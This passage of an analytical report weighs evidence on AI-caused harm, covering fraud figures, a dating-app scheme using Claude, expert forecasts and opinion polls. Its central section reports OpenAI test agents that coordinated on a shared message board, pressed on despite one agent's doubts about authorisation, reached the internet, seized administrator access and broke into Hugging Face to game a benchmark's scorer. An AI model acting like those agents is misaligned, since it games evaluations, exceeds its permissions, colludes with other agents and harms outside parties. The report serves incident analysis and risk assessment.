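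These totals include every kind of cybercrime, with or without AI, so the doubling doesn't measure AI's effect. The growth rate doesn't clearly point to AI either. Losses rose by 26% in 2025, and the totals imply growth of about 27% a year over the two years before. AI systems improved greatly and became much more widely available over this period, but losses did not grow any faster. AI may have sustained a rise that would otherwise have slowed, or most of the growth may have had other causes.

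The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) cites 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Fraudsters used AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives. The average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This might be because AI makes fraud more convincing, or because criminals use AI mainly when a lot of money is at stake.

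SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) argues that the FBI's figure of $893 million is a floor. This is probably true of losses in which AI played some part, because many victims can't tell that a message or voice came from a machine. But the losses AI caused could be lower, because the figure counts the whole loss even if a criminal who used an AI-generated photograph might have succeeded with a stolen one.

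A dating scheme described in Anthropic's September report shows more clearly what AI adds. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The company hired real people for video calls and other tasks Claude could not do.

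Fake dating profiles are an old trick, and the company could have paid people to write the messages. But it would have needed about 350 people working every day, assuming each wrote one message a minute for eight hours. AI removed most of that cost. This is the clearest case here of AI increasing the scale of a harm, although the number of people who received messages does not measure how much money they lost.

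### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious accident arose from tests that OpenAI started on 8 July 2026 using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to work separately and without internet access. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

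Agents that got stuck began to leave messages for one another in an internal OpenAI service they shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned tasks to many others.

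OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model the company had never released. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent stopped for this reason, and another then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

#### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. The flags alone would have been enough to pass, but the agents assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program also checked how they had found each flag and would reject any obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that the main aim of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers.

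OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes their preoccupation with scoring. On either account, the agents attacked to get a better test result. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get around.

A human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses at Hugging Face, including login details that users had accidentally left on the public internet, but no human attacker would have wanted to break in to learn how a test was scored. This attack would therefore not have happened without the agents, whereas most of the misuse described above would probably have gone ahead in some form. Accidents of this kind increase the number of attacks even if the number of people who want to do harm stays the same.

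#### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack carried out from start to finish by a system of AI agents. The company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. A security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day and announced this publicly on 21 July.

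OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had gained internet access. The people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant the May discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test.

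The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They obtained some private data and the login details for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the models or data it offers to the public. Altering those files would have been much more serious, because many other organisations build on them.

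The intrusion was the worst of a series of incidents. In the table, each delay runs from the event to OpenAI's detailed report of 26 August, or to when the public learned of the event, if that was earlier. A conference talk shortly before the report covered some of these events, so several of the delays are upper limits.

| Date in 2026 | System | Consequence | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
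| 26 May | OpenAI's test environment | An agent reached the internet without permission | Up to 92 days |
| 26 June | OpenAI's internal software store | Agents gained an administrator's powers | Up to 61 days |
| 4 July | The same software store | Heavy use by agents caused an outage | Up to 53 days |
| 9 July | An application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | An agent took control of part of it | Up to 48 days |
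| 11 July | Hugging Face | Agents began running code on its servers | 5 days; OpenAI's role, 10 days |
| 19 July | An OpenAI research cluster | Agents gained full administrator access | Up to 38 days |

This sequence is mixed evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view that smaller incidents will give society time to react. Smaller incidents did come first, and the final one did limited damage. But the first known message between agents dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led OpenAI to learn the full story, and OpenAI restarted its tests after receiving warnings. Early warnings are useful only if the people who receive them understand what they mean and have the authority to stop the work.

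### What nobody has recorded

The public record appears to contain no mass-casualty event caused by the misuse of AI, and no case of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) found no public evidence that an AI agent had begun a biological weapons project on its own initiative, bought the materials, done unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or released a pathogen.

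People decided to start the weapons projects that Anthropic uncovered. This is true even of a project in which a small Russian team used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones that were meant to choose human targets and detonate without anyone's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and on some real components.

No agent-led weapons project has been recorded, but the Hugging Face intrusion makes that slightly less reassuring. Before July, no large group of agents was known to have organised an attack on an outside company without being told to. The agents did so through a series of steps towards an ordinary goal. Homeland Security News Wire warns of a similar route in biology, where an agent with a broad research goal and little supervision might do something dangerous that nobody had requested. Biology has far more obstacles, however, because a trained technician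 still has to do the laboratory work.

### Possible is not the same as frequent

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably claim that agents are unable to cooperate on an attack that no person requested. To know how often something happens, we need more information, as a simple equation shows:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share detected × share disclosed

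We usually know how many attacks were disclosed, but not how many occurred. Suppose companies disclose five successful attacks of some kind. If they detect one attack in ten and disclose half of those, there were about 100 attacks. If they detect nine in ten and disclose them all, there were about six. Recorded incidents could also rise because of better detection or greater openness, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

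When Anthropic published its five biological cases, it believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of such possible misuse, so the public count of cases from companies rose from zero to five in a day. The timing of that increase reflects when Anthropic decided to publish and gives almost no information about when the activity began. Anthropic also states that its cases are the most notable, not typical, so they are not a sound basis for estimating what an average misuser does or how much Claude helps them.

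The record misses careful offenders, who split their work into innocent-looking pieces, and it probably also misses most of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Victims may have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet, and intelligence agencies don't publish most of what they know.

Voluntary disclosure also affects what outsiders can find out. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and it praised the company's openness. However, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove information that was not already public. The investigators spent six days at its offices and received more than one thousand records, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern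 influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

METR has since asked for much greater access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training records to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Such a search would supply the number of attempts, which is normally missing. For example, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the Hugging Face case, the 1,200 that joined the message board were at most 6% of them. This percentage comes from one set of tests, with reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks, so it is not a reliable estimate for agents in ordinary use.

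An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. If 1,000 independent attempts at a biological attack had all failed, we could be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about 0.3%. If there had been only ten attempts and all had failed, that limit would be about 26%. Nobody knows whether the number of serious AI-assisted attempts is closer to zero, ten or a thousand. The invented figure of 0.03% in the earlier worked example is consistent with no successful attacks in all three cases.

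The number of known failures is more informative, since many new attempts should produce many failures. The Indian ricin case may be one, but a handful of such cases would not suggest a large increase in attempts. This is modest evidence against the idea that large numbers of novices are now trying. We can infer very little from it about state laboratories, which can hide their failures.

### How the recorded harm compares with serious harm

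The lowest threshold for serious harm is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from a single event. None of the incidents above is known to have killed anyone. The AI-related fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came from more than 22,000 separate complaints and total less than 1% of $100 billion. Many victims never report their losses, but even if a whole year's fraud counted as one event, the true figure would have to be about 112 times the reported one to reach the threshold.

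Even if AI had caused the entire rise in reported cybercrime since 2022, it would account for about $10.6 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the threshold. Fraud does great harm to its victims, but because it consists of many small incidents, it could double several times without counting as serious on this measure. A threshold for single events is useful for defining a catastrophe but poorly suited to measuring the total harm from AI.

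The damage from cyberattacks so far is also a poor guide to what the attackers could have done. OpenAI's agents had extensive access to Hugging Face's systems and used it to look for information about a test. Someone who wanted to destroy data, or to tamper with files that thousands of other organisations use, could have done far more damage with the same access. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money, which gave them a reason to keep their victims in business. At one energy company, they claimed they could control the current in car chargers at customers' homes. If that was true, they could have done more damage there than they chose to.

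## What specialists forecast, and how checked forecasts turned out

No recorded AI incident has come near 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, so nobody can estimate the chance of one that large by counting past cases. Forecasters instead base their estimates on arguments, test results and smaller incidents. Unlike most public warnings, their forecasts specify a threshold and a deadline. A few can already be checked against events, which gives some idea of how far to trust the rest.

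### The first serious event

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts across many subjects) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

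If such an event happens at all, both groups put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. For the experts, that gives roughly:

62% × 25% ≈ 16% by 2031

62% × 50% = 31% by 2035

The superforecasters' figures come out slightly higher, at about 18% and 35%.

These results are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the individual forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that three forecasters give the event a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of ever happening, and a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of happening before 2035 if it happens at all. The median answers, 60% and 50%, multiply to 30%. But the forecasters' individual chances for the event happening before 2035 are 18%, 30% and 9%, and their median is 18%. The shortcut works if the people who think the event most likely also expect it soonest. An exact figure would require both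 answers from each forecaster.

These rough figures imply a fairly steady risk from now until 2050, with about a 3% to 5% chance of such an event each year if one has not already happened. They do not suggest a sharp peak in the next year or two.

The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-enabled military systems came next, and transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. So the 62% is not mainly a forecast about AI-designed plagues. A single airliner crash or a power failure in a heatwave could kill 50 people. The slow adoption that Kapoor and Narayanan expect should delay infrastructure errors more than cyberattacks.

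Such forecasts can change a lot depending on the threshold a question sets. Around the start of 2025, 135 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median chance of 75% on the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Another version of the question raised the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and 36 people gave it 25%.

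The second Metaculus figure is also higher than the panel's 16%, although its threshold is harder to reach. Any malfunction that killed 1,000 people would also count as an AI-driven event that killed 50, so the different thresholds cannot explain the disagreement. The panel's forecast deserves more weight here because the Metaculus figure comes from only 36 volunteers and is much older.

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

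The panel also considered a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute described two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
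|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures in each column apply only if that column's scenario happens, so neither column gives an overall probability. If, for illustration, rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2050 would be about 2.2%. Even with rapid progress, the forecast chance of catastrophe is far below the 62% for the smaller event. These experts mostly expect AI to cause serious harm by 2050 that falls well short of a global catastrophe.

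The median expert's forecast is also far below some warnings from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That is over twice the chance the median expert gives to a catastrophe by 2050 that most people would survive, assuming rapid AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap earlier, with the vast majority of the panel's forecasts falling far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

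Medians hide a great deal of disagreement. A median of 5% may come from a group in which some people say almost zero and others say 30%. Murphy and colleagues calculated that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, as Toner also argues. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The months before the Hugging Face intrusion are mixed evidence for that expectation, since OpenAI had several warnings and kept testing.

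Forecasters also had to decide when to count a catastrophe as caused by AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. By that reasoning, the risk attributed to AI includes some risk that already existed without it.

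### Cybercrime losses

The panel's cybercrime forecasts are easier to check, because the FBI publishes a total every year. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. This expectation fits the recorded cases of fraud. Those who forecast the highest losses thought old computer systems and human habits would leave defenders at a lasting disadvantage.

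But the forecasts imply slower growth than in 2025, when losses rose by 26%. They imply average growth of about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at the 2025 rate, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above the median for rapid progress, though the experts gave a one-in-four chance to $93 billion or more in that scenario. Either they expect banks and police to get better at stopping fraud, or they have underestimated a trend already under way. The totals also include crimes that involve no AI, so only the difference between the two columns, $24 billion in 2031, measures what the experts think faster progress would add.

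### A gloomier group of experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) obtained much more alarming figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

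For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or an equally grave loss of something less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts' average chance of catastrophe by September 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are four of the most severe:

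| Risk | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they were independent of one another, the chance of at least one would be

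1 − (1 − 0.10)^18 ≈ 85%

The 2026 panel estimated about a 16% chance, by 2031, of an event that could kill as few as 50 people. The two groups can't both be right if they were forecasting the same thing.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The 85% depends on an assumption that the study does not support. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they think the risks are probably correlated. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the figures. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help could come under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding up the risks may count one disaster twice.

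If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. That is the lowest value consistent with the averages, and it is still higher than the panel's 16%, so overlap can explain much of the gap but not all of it.

The definition of catastrophe explains more of the difference. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testers pointed out that some of the risks already did more damage than that each year. This suggests that losses could be added up over time to reach the threshold, whereas the 2026 panel forecast a single event. Adding up losses makes the threshold easier to reach. For example, if we fill in the missing years of the panel's slow scenario, reported cybercrime losses for 2026 to 2030 come to about $170 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of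 them. Saeri and colleagues also count damage to democracy and privacy, which the panel's question leaves out.

News coverage left out some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance at one in five that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". Readers could not tell from this that $100 billion in financial losses would also qualify, even if nobody died.

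The study also reports means, while the institute reports medians. A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and two say 80%, the mean is 20% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the typical expert in the study probably gave a lower probability than the headline figures.

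The choice of experts may also have skewed the ratings. All 272 specialise in AI risk, and people who volunteer for a survey on it may be more concerned than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them took part. The rest volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only the risks in his or her own field, and someone who has spent years studying AI weapons, for example, presumably thinks they matter. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

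Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this. They chose specialists because a generalist could hardly tell 24 technical risks apart. That choice was sensible for ranking the risks but less so for estimating their probabilities. They consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a generous standard by which 20% and 2% would be compatible.

A commenter on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum summary of the study, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all causes instead of AI alone. If not, AI may simply have become associated with risks that already existed. This objection is strongest for categories such as environmental harm and inequality, to which the experts gave probabilities of 12% and 11% even with sensible precautions. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where tests show directly what AI adds.

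The 2026 panel is the better guide to timing because its event is more clearly defined, it includes people with a record of accuracy, and extreme answers have little effect on its medians. The 272-expert study is more useful for its ranking, which puts weapons and cyberattacks near the top.

### What worries AI researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and unsure their opinions are. They asked people who had recently written AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their survey drew 4,260 usable responses, and 3,718 people answered this question.

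| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Keeping AI under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk (catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI) | 3.4% |

Deliberate harm was the most common worry, and extinction was a rare one. The 272 specialists, who could each choose three worries, also picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%. So two quite different groups chose deliberate harm most often, although most people in each chose something else.

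The answers rank concerns and have no dates or thresholds, so they can't contradict a forecast. The researchers outside the 3.4% don't necessarily think extinction is impossible, or even unlikely. Someone could believe that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But the answers do show that extinction, which dominated the warnings of September 2026, was not the main worry of most people in the field when the team asked them.

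The survey ran in June and July 2024, before the models and incidents that have made the danger seem closer. Only about 5% of the people invited completed it, and those who did may not be typical. They were optimistic overall, with 87% saying AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

The answers were also hard to categorize, as the researcher who sorted most of them explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam). Few respondents described a particular case, and many left it unclear who would cause the harm or whether it would be deliberate. One answer under "incorrect or inappropriate use" concerned a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. The true share for deliberate harm could therefore be well above 10.6%, but the survey responses don't make clear whether these people had biological weapons or fake videos in mind.

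### The head of MI5

Intelligence agencies know things that survey respondents don't, because they see some of the plots that fail. On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

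He described a change in the threat from biological weapons as "not yet realised", but said he gave this form of misuse the most weight. Answering questions afterwards, he said that unsophisticated attackers might gain new abilities if AI companies' safeguards fail and, separately, that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before. He added that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years and had not found them easy to get.

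In the speech, McCallum confirmed that terrorists in Britain have tried to use AI, which had been missing from the public record. But he gave no numbers, so we can't tell whether the attempts are becoming more common. He also gave no date or probability for a biological attack. The "greatest weight" may reflect how many people such an attack could kill more than how soon he expects one.

McCallum's worry about unsophisticated attackers differs from Filippa Lentzos's emphasis on trained teams. Both may be right about the people they deal with, because MI5 spends much of its time on terrorists with no laboratory training. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) quotes McCallum as saying he is "not easy to alarm". CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate "the bluster from the realities".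 If the centre published even a yearly count of foiled plots involving AI, it would help answer one of the hardest questions about timing.

### The virology forecast: more than five years too late

The best-documented forecasting error comes from biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

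The median respondent did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

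The risk may not now be 1.5% a year, even though the condition for that forecast has come true, because the experts may have imagined that any AI able to pass the test would be highly capable in other ways too. The figures also appear to be rough. The experts gave a slightly lower median risk, 1.25%, on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, which would be a far greater change than a high score on a test.

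If half of non-experts could make the virus, the experts thought two precautions together would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. One was to keep the leading models private and protect them against users who try to get round their safeguards. The other was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best private ones and the heads of AI companies were still asking for a screening law, so the 0.4% forecast depends on stronger precautions than those in place.

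### The laboratory forecast: far too high

The second check comes from the Active Site trial, in which novices tried to complete laboratory tasks with or without AI. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would finish all three core tasks. The medians were:

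| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, and predicted that about five times as many people would finish with AI as actually did. Even the superforecasters' estimates were clearly too high. If the true rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer people finishing in a group of 77 would have been less than 1%.

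The virologists made the largest errors, mostly because they overestimated novices. They expected 30% of participants to finish without AI, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was to learn. They were more modest about what AI would add, forecasting that 40% would finish with it. That is a 1.3-fold increase, almost the same as the trial team's statistical estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, though, so chance may partly explain why their errors were larger than those of other groups.

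The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI. Because so few finished, the trial is much stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the idea that AI helps.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. The forecasters answered after o3 had matched the virologists, but their median was no higher than the earlier experts' baseline, even though their question covered a slightly wider range of events. Their forecasts did not show the fivefold increase predicted in the earlier study.

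When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of about that size was justified after one trial with old models.

The forecasters' answers about future trials show how much they think laboratory skill matters. If a new trial found that 25% of novices finished with AI and only 5% without it, the median forecast for a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in novices' success would only slightly more than double the total risk. On the simplest reading, the forecasters attribute about a third of the risk to people whose success depends on this kind of help, and the rest to accidents or people who already have the skills.

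### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

Forecasters underestimated by years how quickly AI would master a difficult test, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in practice. AISI also underestimated AI's progress. It built the cyber test Zero Energy believing that no public model would solve it in 2026, but two did.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
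| AI matches the best virology team on a test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| A public model solves Zero Energy | Not in 2026 | Two models by 1 December 2026 |
| Novices with AI finish the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

Three cases are too few to prove a general rule, and different people made the forecasts. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, and it suggests moving the panel's dates earlier for cyberattacks and later for biology. Cyberattack tests are close to the real task because the model does the work itself, so if forecasters predict test results too late, they may also predict cyberattacks too late. The 2026 panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the Astra models solved Zero Energy, so its estimate of 16% by 2031 may already be too low. In biology, a person still has to turn the model's answers into laboratory work, and forecasters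 have so far been too quick to assume that this will go well.

The forecasters may now be making the opposite mistake. After seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and only 11% in 2030. This looks too cautious, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice caused many of the failures and that newer models no longer give some of it. The forecasters seem to have projected the weak result from mid-2025 models onto models that will be five years newer.

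None of these checks concerns harm itself, and forecasts of the rarest disasters cannot be checked directly in a useful time. Whether the chance of a large epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5% a year, there will probably not be one in 2028. It would take about 250 years without one for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. That is why forecasts of intermediate steps, such as test scores and laboratory results, which can be checked sooner, are so valuable.

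Even forecasts that can be checked need careful wording. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

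The next clear test is the FBI's total for cybercrime losses in 2026. The panel's median forecasts were $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A repeat of the Active Site trial would be more informative about biology. If 20% of novices using current models finished the core tasks, forecasters would have underestimated AI's practical help for the first time, and they would need to raise their low estimates of biological risk.

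## What the public expects

Opinion polls can measure how worried people are about AI, when they expect it to do harm, and how much the issue matters to them compared with others. A person can fear AI but expect no serious harm for thirty years, and vote mainly on food prices. Pollsters often ask about worry but seldom about timing, so most claims about what the public thinks of AI's dangers describe only how worried people are.

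### Worry in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. It reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it for harm. So the public fears misuse more than AI acting on its own, although the best-known AI incident of the summer was an attack that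 no person had ordered.

A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October asked about particular risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
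| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, which fits the evidence from tests and incidents. The share of Americans who worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm was also 73%, in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that The Straits Times reported in September. A headline saying that three in four Americans fear AI could therefore be about extinction, hacking or careless companies.

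Both Democrats and Republicans worry about AI, but the worry is more common among Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. In AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly.

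Much of this worry existed before the September warnings. They may have increased it, but it is unclear by how much. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in two surveys of largely the same people, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July.

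### How wording changes the answer

Poll results about extinction depend heavily on the question asked. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's call. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) adds the three figures together and reports in its headline that 63% of Americans believe an AI apocalypse is possible.

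Earlier in the year, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% said it was. Depending on the poll and where one draws the line, the share of Americans who fear extinction is anywhere from 17% to 73%:

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
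| Politico, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC News, October | High risk of extinction | 33% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Significant risk or worse | 37% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Moderate risk or worse | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

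Sampling error cannot explain a range this wide. The usual margin of error, in which 95% of samples should fall, is

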